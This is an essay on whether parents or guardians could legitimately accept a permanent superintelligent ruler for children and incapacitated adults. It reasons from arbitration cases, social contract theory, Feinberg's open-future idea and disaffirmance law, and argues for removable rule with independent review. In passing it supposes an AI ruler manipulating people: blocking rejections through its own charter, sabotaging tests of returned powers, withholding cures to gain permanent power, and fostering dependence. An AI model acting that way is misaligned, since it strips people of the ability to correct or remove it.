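Courts have been more willing to enforce arbitration clauses that parents sign for their children. These clauses send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), 12-year-old Andrew Hojnowski said an aggressive skateboarder had forced him off a ramp, breaking his thigh bone. His mother had signed both a release and an arbitration clause. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected the release but enforced the clause, because arbitration changes only where a child pursues a claim. Florida's highest court reached a similar position, enforcing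 an arbitration clause in 2005 after hyenas killed a boy on safari and rejecting the release in *Kirton* three years later.

Pennsylvania's highest court disagreed in September 2025. An adult had jumped on three-year-old Isabella Santiago's trampoline and thrown her off, fracturing her knee, and her mother had signed the park's terms. Donohue (2025), in *Santiago v. Philly Trampoline Park, LLC*, explained for the majority that parents have authority over a child's care but not over her property, including legal claims, unless a court grants it. In court, a guardian would have to act for Isabella alone, and a judge would supervise the guardian and approve any settlement. The arbitrator's rules provided for none of this. The arbitration clause therefore took away protections that Isabella needed because she was too young to look after her own claim.

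Brobson (2025), dissenting in part, replied that Isabella's claim was intact and that arbitration might suit an injured child better because it is quick and cheap. He did not think judges were better placed than parents to choose. His view would have prevailed if Isabella had been hurt in New Jersey. In a case on the New Jersey Courts website, a four-year-old who broke her leg at a park in the same chain had to arbitrate because her father had accepted the terms.

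| State | Parent releases the child's claim | Parent agrees to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Binding for nonprofit sports (1998) | Binding, according to an appeal court |
| Colorado | Void (2002), then allowed for negligence by statute (2003) | Not at issue in *Cooper* |
| New Jersey | Void for commercial recreation (2006) | Binding (2006) |
| Florida | Void for commercial activities (2008), then allowed for inherent risks by statute | Binding (2005) |
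| Pennsylvania | Left open in *Santiago* | Void (2025) |

Accepting a ruler on a child's behalf might look like choosing a forum, because the child would keep all her rights and a superintelligence would settle disputes about them instead of a human government. Brobson's argument would be quite good if the superintelligence were faster and fairer than human judges.

The arbitrator in Andrew's case did not own the skate park, but a superintelligence with final power would judge complaints about its own conduct. Arbitration also depends on courts. The New Jersey court would have refused to enforce the clause if the park had obtained it by fraud or duress, and a winning party needs a court to enforce an award if the other side won't pay. Under an irrevocable grant of power, no court could do either against the ruler's wishes. The child could still complain, but only the ruler could decide whether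 her complaint had any effect, so her parents would in substance have given up her claim.

Accepting a removable ruler with a limited role would be much more like choosing a forum, provided independent courts could still hear her case against the ruler. Even then, *Santiago* shows that a forum built for competent adults may fail children, so the new institutions would have to give her an independent guardian and someone to supervise that guardian.

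### When using a service counts as agreeing

A recent California case came close to binding children to a company's terms because they had enjoyed its service. The National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) reports that six children under 13 sued the streaming device maker Roku for allegedly collecting data such as their voice recordings and locations. Their parents had ticked a box accepting Roku's terms, which included an arbitration clause. None of the parents opted out of the clause within the 30 days allowed.

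In *A.A. v. Roku*, a federal district court ordered the children to arbitrate under *equitable estoppel*, a doctrine that stops people from taking the benefits of an agreement while avoiding its burdens. The children had not accepted any agreement themselves, but they had watched programmes through their parents' accounts with their parents' knowledge.

Holding children to a service's terms because they use it is defensible for a streaming stick. If children could ignore the terms, anyone could avoid them by having somebody else open the account, and a family that dislikes the terms can unplug the device. The same reasoning becomes dangerous when the service is government. Every child under a superintelligence would drink its water and attend its schools, and none could decline them. If enjoying those benefits counted as accepting the ruler's terms, every child would be bound without a parent's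 consent and with no way to refuse.

Private-law cases have a more basic limitation as precedents. A release covers one activity that the family could have skipped, and a mother who signs it for her son does not bind other children. Damages can at least partly make up for a broken leg. The rules can also be corrected, as when Colorado's legislature overturned *Cooper* within a year. The legislature could reverse itself again if too many children were getting hurt, whereas an irrevocable grant would remove the legislature that could make such a correction.

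These cases are a better guide to the terms on which parents might accept a removable ruler. Following Colorado's statute, parents could accept the risk of the ruler's honest mistakes but keep their children's claims for reckless or deliberate harm. Subjects would often struggle to tell an honest mistake from a reckless one, because the ruler would understand its own reasoning far better than they do. The ruler should therefore have to convince a court, which it could neither appoint nor overrule, that a harm was an honest mistake.

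## Whether anyone can bind a child for life

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau considered whether a parent can commit a child to a government, a question the courts that ruled on ski clubs and trampoline parks never had to decide. All three thought political authority rests on some kind of agreement, so each had to explain how that authority could bind people who were too young to agree or not yet born.

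### Hobbes's two answers

Chapter 16 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, distinguishes the *actor*, who acts in someone else's name, from the *author*, who owns what the actor does. If I authorise an agent to sell my horse, I am the author of the sale, and it binds me as though I had made it myself, provided the agent stayed within the limits I set. If the agent only pretended to have my authority, the agreement binds the agent alone.

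Hobbes lets guardians act for children and "madmen", but he holds that a person without reason cannot be the "author" of a guardian's act, meaning the one who authorises it. The person becomes its author only if they later gain or recover their reason and judge the act reasonable. Until then, the guardian's authority comes from whoever has the right to govern the dependent. Similarly, a bridge cannot authorise anything, but an overseer can act for it with its owner's authority.

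Suppose a mother accepts a permanent superintelligent ruler on behalf of her six-year-old daughter. On this account, the daughter becomes an author of that acceptance only if she judges it reasonable at eighteen. If she judges it unreasonable, her mother's acceptance gives her no obligation to the ruler, because Hobbes holds that a covenant obliges only its authors.

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, "Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical", Hobbes says that parents have dominion over a child because the child consents, not because they begot it. An infant can hardly consent to anything, but Hobbes supposes that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy them. A mother who feeds her baby therefore gains dominion over it. If she abandons the baby and a stranger rears it, the stranger gains dominion instead. Whoever has dominion over the child also has dominion over the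 child's children and grandchildren.

On Hobbes's account, a superintelligence that fed and healed the world's children would easily qualify for authority over them, without any parent's consent. Hobbes would also reject the objection that people had submitted only out of fear, because he thinks that promises made from fear of death are binding.

The two chapters are hard to reconcile. Hobbes says in one that a child cannot be the author of anything before it can reason, and in the other that an infant has in effect already made a promise. Perhaps he means that anyone who could reason would promise to obey rather than die. If so, the argument depends on what would happen without the ruler. Hobbes thinks that people without a sovereign face perpetual war, and the argument would be very strong if that were the alternative to superintelligent rule. It is much weaker if the alternative is an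 elected government or a superintelligence that people can remove.

Hobbes would doubt that a sovereign can be removable, since whoever can limit a ruler must be more powerful than the ruler. On that view, the people who could dismiss the superintelligence would be the real sovereign, and a cautious proxy should want this.

### Locke and the empty places

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) also gives power over an abandoned child to whoever rears it, but concludes that even a devoted mother cannot make rules that bind her children for life. Locke argues that parents have power because they have a duty to look after children who cannot yet reason, and that a father who stops caring for his children loses that power. He compares a child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. He also points out that governments do not ask children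 for oaths of allegiance.

In a later chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke applies this to politics. A father can promise his own obedience, but he cannot "by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". He can leave his son land on condition that the son joins the state that governs it, but the son can turn down the land. Children grow up and join one at a time, so people hardly notice and wrongly conclude that the children were subjects from birth.

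Most adults never swear allegiance to anyone, so Locke relies on *tacit consent*. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws. This standard for consent is very low, but the obligation ends when the person leaves. Someone who has consented only tacitly may join another state or help start a new one in unoccupied places, while someone who has expressly agreed to join must normally remain a subject for life. Locke could therefore accept an adult's lifelong promise to a superintelligence, although he argues elsewhere in the book that people may remove a government that betrays their trust. He could not accept a parent making that promise for a child.

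Suppose that the superintelligence governs the whole world. The six-year-old turns eighteen without having promised anything. By Locke's standard, she tacitly consents every day because she walks on the ruler's roads and sleeps in its territory. Yet she has no other state to join and no unoccupied place in which to start one. The condition on inherited land was fairly harmless when a son could decline the farm, but it now applies to all land.

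Tacit consent is weak evidence of agreement even in a world with many countries. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language is not free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Under a world ruler, nobody could leave, because there would be no other country to move to.

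Locke raised something close to this case to ridicule his opponents, who said that everyone is born under some government, so nobody is free to start a new one. He answered that if birth settled allegiance, there could be only one lawful government in the world, and he challenged them to show which it was. He also observed that people had kept founding new states as long as there was "room enough". A superintelligence with worldwide power would provide a single government and leave no room to found others.

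The ruler could set aside an island for people who refuse its rule. Whether the island offered a real way out would depend partly on what people found there. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) describes the right to leave a religion as including the ability to enter a new community of one's choosing. In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), a California appeal court refused to send a former Scientologist's dispute to Scientology's own arbitrators, because this would "bind members irrevocably" to a faith they had a right to leave. An island with good schools and a few million people would be a better refuge than an empty one. But a girl who moved there at eighteen might have to give up her family, and the island would survive only as long as the ruler allowed it, unless someone else was strong enough to protect it.

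### Conditions, but not a gift

If people cannot leave a government, they need some power to change it. Rousseau comes close to saying this in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He was answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had argued that if a man can make himself a slave, a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau replies that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Until they are old enough to decide, their father may set conditions in their name for their preservation and welfare, but he may not give them away "irrevocably and without conditions". Rousseau concludes that an absolute government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be absolute.

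The six-year-old's mother could therefore help her daughter by insisting on medical care, schools that the ruler does not run, and a date by which the girl can vote on whether to keep the ruler.

If nobody can enforce the conditions of an irrevocable grant, the child has only the ruler's word that they will be kept. This is a problem for a supporter of permanent rule who reads the "and" in Rousseau's phrase as perhaps allowing a parent to make an irrevocable grant with conditions, such as a promise never to harm anyone. Rousseau makes a similar point about slaves, who can have no rights against a master if everything they have, including their rights, already belongs to the master.

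Rousseau also denies that peace is enough to justify submitting to a ruler. The Greeks whom the Cyclops shut in his cave lived peacefully while they waited for him to eat them. The comparison is unfair to a benevolent superintelligence, but peace under a superintelligence would be poor evidence of its intentions, as it was in the cave.

Requiring a vote "every generation" is vague, because people come of age every day. If the vote came every ten years, a girl who turned eighteen just after one would be nearly 28 before she could take part. If it came every seventy years, she would be nearly 88, and many people would never vote. She could also be outvoted. Locke accepts that a majority may decide for everyone who has joined a society, because unanimity is almost impossible. A ten-year wait followed by a defeat is a normal hardship of politics, but under a permanent ruler she would have no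 future vote to wait for.

### People who never reach the moment of choice

These answers depend heavily on the child growing up and becoming able to make their own decisions, which the woman with a profound intellectual disability will never be able to do. In section 60 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that people like her remain under the government of others for as long as they cannot govern themselves. He quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who wrote that their guardians should "seek and procure their good for them".

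A woman who will always need a guardian does not always need the same one, so she still has something to lose under a permanent ruler. If her brother is her guardian, he may die before her or lose interest, and a court can then appoint somebody better. On Locke's account, parents who give up caring for a child lose their authority, and the same rule would end the authority of a ruler that neglected her. Being able to replace her guardian therefore matters to her in much the way that coming of age matters to a child.

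Under Hobbes's rule in chapter 16, she will never be the author of the acceptance, because she will never judge it reasonable. It will always be the act of her brother and of whoever authorised him, which is at least an honest description. The man with advanced dementia is different because he was once free to choose. Locke's rule lets his daughter look after him, but only he could have given the express promise that makes someone a subject for life.

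### Rights in trust

In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg explained how people can wrong a future adult by what they do to the child. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) summarises his theory before criticising it. Children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, and have others, such as a right to food, because they depend on adults. Only adults can exercise certain other rights, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that children already hold these adult rights *in trust*, so other people must save these rights for them until they can use them.

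Someone can violate a child's right in trust before she is able to exercise it. A two-month-old baby cannot walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk down the street. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the child's *right to an open future*. A say in who governs is plausibly one of them. If a proxy makes an irrevocable grant of authority on behalf of a six-year-old, she will already have lost that say when she turns eighteen.

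Millum thinks the example of the legs is misleading. Cutting off a baby's legs injures her now, and would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. It also destroys an ability, whereas most disputes about children concern particular opportunities. A person can have the right to own property, for instance, without having a right to any particular house.

Both points apply to the irrevocable grant, which would not injure the girl or impair her ability to think about politics. But Millum's property example also supports her case. A girl whose parents do not buy her a house still has the right to own property, but she would lose that right under a law that barred her from ever owning anything. The grant is more like the law, because it would deny her any part in choosing a government, not just the government she prefers.

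Millum also objects to Feinberg's apparent reasoning that since it will be wrong to make certain choices for the girl when she is grown, it must be wrong to make them now. Millum argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A six-year-old has not decided anything about government, so there is no decision to respect.

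Millum's objection works well against the claim that parents violate their daughter's autonomy by not giving her piano lessons, but it does much less to defend an irrevocable grant of authority, which will still be in force when she is thirty. If she then wants a different ruler, the grant will override the decision of an autonomous adult, and the objection doesn't make that easier to justify. Her parents will have arranged this in advance, as someone might set a trap for a person who is not yet born.

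Millum's later article *No right to an open future* concludes that children have no distinctive right of this kind, and that the sound claims people make in its name rest on children's interests or on other familiar rights. That may well be correct, but the girl's case against the grant needs only the ordinary political rights she will have as an adult.

### What Amish parents leave to their children

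Feinberg developed his theory through a dispute about compulsory schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers from Amish churches withdrew theirs at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade. They believed high school would endanger the whole family's salvation. A county court fined them $5 each.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) sided with the Amish fathers. Chief Justice Burger thought that another year or two of school would add little for children who were learning farm work at home. Wisconsin argued that leaving school early could prevent them from choosing intelligently between Amish life and the outside world. Burger answered that the same objection would apply to any church school, and that a state that forced these children into high school would itself be shaping their religious future. He added that the state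 may limit parents' power if their decision endangers a child's health or safety.

Justice White agreed with the result but found the case close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state may try to give them an option other than the life they know. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* (Lee, 2025), Feinberg sympathized more with White's opinion than with Burger's and thought the parents were severely restricting their children's lives.

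Justice Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children for their views. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school, so Douglas accepted her father's exemption. He wanted hearings for Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, who had not testified, because a child who left school so early might be "forever barred" from the modern world, and the future at stake was the child's, not the parents'. By the same reasoning, if a 15-year-old objects to a permanent ruler, her parents should not settle the matter without her. This reasoning protects a six-year-old less, since she needs somebody to keep the question open until she can answer it.

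American courts long treated *Yoder* as a special case about the Amish, but in 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* to let Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents withdraw their children from lessons using LGBTQ+ storybooks (*Yoders Rumspringa*, Canopy Forum, 2026). Later that year, West Virginia's highest court let a young boy stay with the Amish family that had adopted his three sisters, although his guardian ad litem argued that he would lose access to education, healthcare and technology. A parent who wanted to accept a superintelligence on religious grounds could find some encouragement in these rulings.

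But Amish parents do not make the lifelong commitment for their children, who choose in late adolescence whether to join the church through baptism. Douglas cited one Pennsylvania church in which 30% had left, and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Their schooling may have made leaving much harder, but the decision was still theirs. The Amish case would resemble an irrevocable grant only if the Amish baptised their babies and there were nowhere outside the community to go.

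### No upbringing keeps everything open

Claudia Mills objects in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that no upbringing can keep all of a child's options open. A girl who spends every afternoon at gymnastics cannot spend the same afternoons learning the violin. An Amish girl will probably never be a physicist, but a girl from Chicago will probably never speak Pennsylvania Dutch or feel at home on an Amish farm. Counting their options will not show whose future is more open.

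Millum adds cases in which parents limit a child's options without seeming to violate the child's rights. If a sect admits only people baptised as infants, a father who turns down its offer to baptise his daughter closes off that church to her for life. A mother who takes a better job in another city may have to move her son to a school without music lessons. If children had a right to as much opportunity as possible, parents or the state would have to give each of them the means to publish a newspaper.

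Most people who use Feinberg's idea therefore defend a narrower version. Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson point out in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2024) that Feinberg himself wrote that children have the right "only in some, not all respects". In *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2006), Mianna Lotz wants parents to help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and to teach children to reflect critically. Millum finds such versions plausible but complains that Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options to protect, so that decision has to rest on other moral arguments.

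There is a good argument of this kind about the choice of a government. People use political power to reopen other options. They can found a music school, legalise a banned religion or pay for schooling that someone missed. A person who loses all political power therefore also loses a way to correct her other losses.

Mills's objection also has little force when the choice is between a removable ruler and an irrevocable one. A girl could have the same doctors, teachers and piano lessons under either. If the ruler were removable, she could later help to dismiss it, or vote to keep it for the rest of her life. She would lose only whatever permanence itself provides, such as an end to struggles over who should rule next.

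### Refusal cannot always be undone

Refusing the ruler also closes off a child's possible futures. If a superintelligence could cure childhood leukaemia, a girl whose parents refused its rule could die of the disease at nine and have no future at all. *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Feldman 2021) argues along these lines that children may have a right to vaccines. The *Yoder* majority's exception for health and safety also counts against parents who would let a child die to preserve her later choices.

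People on both sides of the dispute over puberty blockers appeal to Feinberg. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that children with gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between their sex and their sense of gender) keep the most options if decisions about medical transition wait until adulthood. They report the reply that letting puberty continue is also partly irreversible. Lee makes that reply central and argues that we must compare the options that treatment would close off with those that refusing it would close off. Lee disagrees sharply with Jorgensen and colleagues about the medical evidence, but Lee's method seems right, because waiting does not necessarily keep the most options open.

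To illustrate the comparison for superintelligent rule, suppose that the ruler is good and that, out of a million six-year-olds, 5,000 will die before they are eighteen from diseases that only the ruler could cure. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Deaths before eighteen | Survivors with a say at eighteen |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the children are grown | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Accept irrevocably | 0 | 0 |
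| Accept with a way out | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the ruler's offer still stands in twelve years, the 995,000 can reverse their parents' refusal, but the 5,000 cannot. None of the children could reverse an irrevocable grant.

Proxies can reasonably postpone deciding whether to accept a superintelligence's authority when nobody will die because of the delay. The superintelligence might share its cures while acting only as an adviser, and then a sick child would not need it to rule. Proxies cannot wait until there are no children left to decide for, because there will always be more, but they can keep postponing any permanent commitment.

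If the superintelligence has to govern to deliver the cures, perhaps because it must run hospitals and factories everywhere, postponing acceptance of its rule leaves the sick child untreated. Accepting its rule with a way out answers the objection, because the sick child gets her treatment and the healthy child still has a say.

Being able to remove the ruler may mean that more children die, though. Human supervisors might delay some treatments, so that a removable ruler saved only 4,500 of the 5,000. The 500 additional deaths would amount to one child in 2,000. A proxy who did not know which children would fall ill could reasonably accept that risk to protect all of them from a ruler that might turn out badly. A risk of one in ten would be very hard to defend. The parents of a child who is already ill may reject even the smaller risk, and nobody should call them selfish for it.

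The way out also has to remain usable. If people had not removed the ruler after fifty years, that might be because it had governed well or because they had lost the ability to remove it. It would be reassuring if, by then, they had taken some power away from it against its advice and it had complied.

If the superintelligence will save the children only in return for permanent power, parents can neither postpone the commitment nor keep a way out of it. They might give in, as they might pay a ransom. Hobbes would hold them to such a bargain, but most people today would say that a kidnapper gains no rights by it. The superintelligence's willingness to let the children die otherwise would also be an excellent reason to doubt its benevolence.

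The choice is harder if permanence really is necessary and nobody is making threats. Suppose independent experts establish that most children will die without the ruler, and that any mechanism for removing it would cause the same disaster. A proxy who wants to protect the children's future then has reason to accept, since a life without political power still leaves far more open than an early death. Rawls's trustees, who secure the things a person will want whatever else she wants, would presumably accept too. If 5,000 children in a million would die without the ruler, the answer is much less clear. The sick child's proxy has good reason to accept and the healthy child's proxy has good reason to refuse. Feinberg's theory cannot settle the matter, because keeping one child's future open means partly closing the other's.

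Even if a father is right to accept on these terms, because his daughter would otherwise die, he does not bind her for life. On Locke's and Rousseau's views, his acceptance does not oblige her to obey for ever. On Hobbes's view in chapter 16 of Leviathan, it obliges her only if she comes to judge it reasonable. If she discovers at thirty that people can safely remove the ruler after all, her father's acceptance gives her no reason to keep the ruler in place.

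## How a dependent could later reject the arrangement

A woman who learns at thirty what her father accepted for her would want a way to undo it. Contract law gives young people something similar. A contract that a child signs is *voidable*, meaning that it holds unless the child cancels, or *disaffirms*, it. California's *Family Code § 6710* (1992) lets people disaffirm before they turn 18 or "within a reasonable time afterwards". Someone who carries on with the contract as an adult may thereby *ratify* it, and can then no longer cancel.

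### Cancelling a contract made in childhood

In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2024), heard by the California Court of Appeal, a boy who played the free video game Apex Legends sued its maker, alleging that it tricked players, especially children, into buying virtual currency. To play, he had clicked through an agreement that sent disputes to an arbitrator. When the company invoked the agreement, he declared that he disaffirmed any contract he had accepted through his account. The court held that this declaration was enough to cancel the agreement, because a minor can do so in any words that make the intention clear. It explained that the law protects minors from their own poor judgment and other people's schemes, and so discourages adults from making contracts with them.

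An adult who makes an agreement with a child takes the risk that the child will back out. If the same rule applied to governments, a superintelligence that wanted lasting acceptance would have to get it from the child once she had grown up.

A "reasonable time" is usually short. LCW's *individual who filed lawsuit within eight months of turning 18 years old* describes a California fast-food worker who signed an arbitration agreement at 16 and stayed in the job for four months after her eighteenth birthday. Her employer argued that she had ratified the agreement by continuing to work, but the court let her disaffirm it. Eight months is long enough to judge a restaurant job but far too short to judge a government, whose worst faults might appear when a dependent is fifty. A dependent's right to reject a ruler should therefore recur throughout her life, like her right to vote, and should not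 lapse if she fails to use it at eighteen.

Courts disagree about whether a child can cancel something a parent signed. In *Melendez v. Ethical Culture Fieldston School*, two sisters, aged 16 and 10, sued their former school in New York for race discrimination. Their mother had signed enrolment contracts with arbitration clauses. Oetken (2025), a federal judge, held that the girls could cancel what their mother had signed for them, though she remained bound herself. The ruling may not stand, since Spiro and Harwood (2025), in *Allowing Minors to Repudiate Their Agreements to Arbitrate*, reported that a federal appeals court would review it.

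In *Beverly v. Sabo Eventing* (2026), the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. Madison Beverly was hurt while dismounting a horse at a riding school that had allegedly replaced part of a stirrup with a hair tie. The court held that she could not disaffirm the arbitration clause her mother had signed, because the statute protects children from their own unwise contracts, not from contracts their parents make for them. The opinion is unpublished, so it sets no precedent, but it relies on a line of older California cases.

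This reasoning is sensible for riding lessons, where a parent's judgment already gives the child some protection. If it were applied to a permanent ruler, a girl who accepted the ruler herself at six could cancel at eighteen, but she could not if her father had accepted for her. Anyone who wanted permanent power would therefore seek consent from parents instead of children. Oetken's rule is much safer here, because a father has no experience of superintelligent rule that would make his judgment a substitute for hers.

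### Paying back the benefits

Under New York law, a minor who cancels a contract must normally return any benefit received, or its value. Oetken cites a student who cancelled after three days of lessons at a dental college and would have had to account for the lessons if he had attended more. In another old case, a court held a young man who had worked for a milk company to his promise not to compete with it, because he could not hand back what he had learned about its customers.

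A girl the ruler has cured of leukaemia cannot return the cure either. If she had to repay its full value before rejecting the ruler, the people the ruler had helped most would be the least free to reject it. But Oetken did not think that receiving a benefit ends the right to cancel. In his view, the milk case applies only where the young person can keep using the benefit to the other side's detriment, and the girl's good health does the ruler no harm.

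Supporters of the ruler might have more success with the exception for *necessaries*, such as food and shelter. A minor usually cannot disaffirm a contract for these, and government is arguably as necessary as food. Traditionally, however, a minor who buys necessaries owes a reasonable price for them, whatever the contract's terms. By that standard, the dependent might owe taxes for the hospitals and roads she has used, but she would not owe lifelong obedience.

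### What continued use proves

Young people often keep using a service after they have tried to cancel its terms. The boy in the Apex Legends case last played thirteen days after he sued, and the judges still accepted his disaffirmance. A girl known as R.G. and her parents sued the gaming platform Roblox in 2025 over its alleged collection of data, but she kept using it until at least September of that year. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) held that she had not effectively disaffirmed before then, since she could not enjoy the platform's benefits while escaping its terms. The court also considered her bound through her parents, who had helped to set up her account. She kept the right to disaffirm later.

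Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, used a similar argument in Los Angeles against a boy known as I.H.G. According to Daily Journal's *Epic says continued Fortnite play revives minor's arbitration agreement* (2026), the company had discovered accounts showing that he kept playing after disaffirming its user agreement. Daily Journal's *Fortnite addiction keeps teen's claims out of arbitration* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence Riff ruled in September that the boy's alleged addiction had impaired his ability to stop voluntarily, so his continued play did not revive the agreement. Riff said that existing case law did not address the question.

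This is one trial judge's ruling, and companies have won similar disputes. In August, Riff had tentatively sent four of five game-addiction lawsuits to arbitration (Daily Journal, *Judge tentatively sends most video game addiction claims to arbitration*, 2026). A federal judge in Pennsylvania sent another child's case to arbitration in May (Kang, *Roblox, Microsoft, Epic Win Arbitration Bid In Addiction Suit*, 2026). In another case, a girl under 13 had to arbitrate because she had opened an account herself and played regularly (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Games Wins Renewed Bid to Arbitrate Kid's Privacy Claims*, 2025).

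Riff's reasoning about what conduct can prove still holds. Continued use is evidence of agreement only if people who disagree are more likely to stop. Suppose that 90% of players who are happy with a game's terms keep playing, but only 30% of those who reject them do. Seeing someone keep playing then triples the odds that she is happy with the terms. If nobody can live without the ruler's services, both figures are 100% for those services, and using them is no evidence of agreement.

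The Roblox court was also concerned with fairness, which matters even when using a service does not prove acceptance. It seems unfair to take the ruler's medicine and refuse to contribute to its cost, so a dependent who uses the ruler's services could be obliged to do their share while using them. That would not ratify the arrangement, just as nobody thinks a citizen who votes against the government endorses it by paying her taxes and stopping at red lights.

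A superintelligence could also make its services harder to give up than any video game, for instance by offering every teenager a companion who understood her better than her friends did.

### Who decides whether she has left

The agreement in the Apex Legends case let the arbitrator decide whether the agreement was valid. The court reasoned that the boy had cancelled that clause along with the rest of the agreement, so a judge, rather than the arbitrator, could rule on his disaffirmance.

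Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) discusses the *Williams* case, in which a minor had sent a letter disaffirming "all contracts". The court treated this as a challenge to the terms as a whole, which the arbitrator had to decide. It distinguished the earlier boy's case because he had disaffirmed "any" contract. This difference in wording seems a poor basis for deciding a child's freedom.

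Two federal appeals courts have also sent this question to arbitrators. Oetken disagreed with them, reasoning that a court cannot enforce one clause of a contract on its own if the child has cancelled the whole contract. His approach is better for a child who wants to reject a ruler. A superintelligence that interpreted its own charter could block her rejection without forbidding it, by finding that she had used the wrong form, or that her decision showed signs of stress and she should wait a year.

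### Adults who recover their rights

Unlike a child, a man who recovers from a brain injury can regain his rights without having to reach a certain age. Under the uniform guardianship act for American states, once he gives the court some evidence that his guardianship should end, the court must end it unless somebody proves that the grounds for it still exist.

Some countries also review guardianship without waiting for a request. German courts must reconsider it at least every seven years, and must first do so within two years if they imposed it against the person's stated will. In England and Wales, the standard authorisation that lets a care home deprive a resident of liberty lasts at most a year. Such deadlines help people who cannot file a petition or do not realise that they can.

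The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under a conservatorship that began in 2008, with her father in charge for most of that time. While under it, she toured, recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. In June 2021 she told the court that she had not known she could ask to end it. The judge let her choose her own lawyer the following month and ended the conservatorship in November.

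Her success during those years did not settle whether she needed the conservatorship. Supporters could say that it was working, while her fans could say that a woman who performed several nights a week did not need it. The same problem would arise after forty good years under a superintelligence, since nobody would know whether people had flourished because of its control or could have managed without it.

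Courts can get better evidence by returning one power at a time. A judge might let someone manage a small bank account for six months and see whether they pay the rent. People could similarly take back control of the schools in one region from a ruler for ten years. If the schools got much worse, that would be a reason to return them, though the test would be fair only if the ruler did not sabotage it.

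A review is very unlikely to restore anything for the man with advanced dementia, but it can still replace a poor guardian or relax a restriction he no longer needs. While he had capacity, he might also have written that nobody should ever count him as having accepted an unelected ruler. His daughter could enter that statement in the record. This would prevent the ruler from claiming his support, although the ruler would still govern him.

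The woman with a profound intellectual disability will never recover rights she has not been able to exercise, and she left no earlier statement. The California disaffirmance statute suggests a possible substitute for personal rejection, because it lets someone else cancel a commitment for a person who no longer can. If a minor dies before the time for disaffirming runs out, the minor's heirs or personal representative may disaffirm instead.

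A proxy should be able to reject a permanent ruler for the woman but not accept one, because only a rejection leaves later proxies free to decide again. Her brother should not have this power alone, since he visits rarely and might stop paying attention. An independent body could also have standing to demand a review when her weight falls, when she keeps resisting her carers, or when people like her start dying younger than their neighbours. It would act on evidence about her welfare and would not have to pretend that she had formed an opinion of the ruler.

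### Amish baptism

At about 16, Amish young people enter a period called *rumspringa*, in which they socialise with much less supervision before choosing whether to be baptised. Some buy smartphones or cars, though many do neither. Most who join the church are baptised between about 18 and 22. Stricter churches shun members who break their baptismal vows, but a young person who never takes the vows can usually keep seeing their family.

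By recent estimates, about 85% of Amish children join the church, a considerably higher share than in the churches whose losses Justice Douglas cited in 1972. The share varies widely, even in and around Holmes County, Ohio, where one strict group has kept more than 90% of its children and the New Order Amish have kept roughly 60%.

The political scientist Steven Mazie argued in 2005 that rumspringa does not give Amish teenagers a real opportunity to leave, because their schooling ends early, nearly everyone they love is Amish, and a few years of parties teach them little about how other people live. Defenders of rumspringa can reply that many young Amish work alongside outsiders, that about one in seven leaves, and that the rest may stay because they like a life with close families and useful work.

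The retention rate cannot settle this disagreement, since a good community and a closed one would both keep most of their children. A high rate would be even weaker evidence under a superintelligence, which might produce self-reinforcing preferences. Comparing rates across different upbringings would help. The sociologist Thomas Meyers found that Amish children in Indiana who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish schools. That suggests schooling influences the choice, although parents who picked public schools may have differed in other ways too.

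New Order Amish children may also leave more often because they have easier places to go. Someone who gives up the horse and buggy can join a nearby Mennonite church, where the hymns and the cooking are familiar. A teenager from a stricter group has to adjust to a much less familiar life. Two young people with the same formal right to leave can therefore have very different chances of using it.

### What a real right of rejection needs

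These precedents suggest six conditions for rejecting a ruler. The cases of the fast-food worker and the German courts show the value of a fixed, recurring date, and Spears's ignorance shows the need for independent information. The Amish dispute supports three more: an upbringing that nobody has designed to secure their consent, somewhere else to go, and no penalty for refusing. The disputes over arbitrators show why the ruler must not be able to block a rejection.

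| Condition | The six-year-old | The man with advanced dementia | The woman with a profound intellectual disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | A choice soon after eighteen, then at regular intervals | A review within months, because he may not live for years | Regular reviews for life |
| Independent information | Teachers and records that the ruler does not control | His old letters, and outside reports on his care | Care records and unannounced visits |
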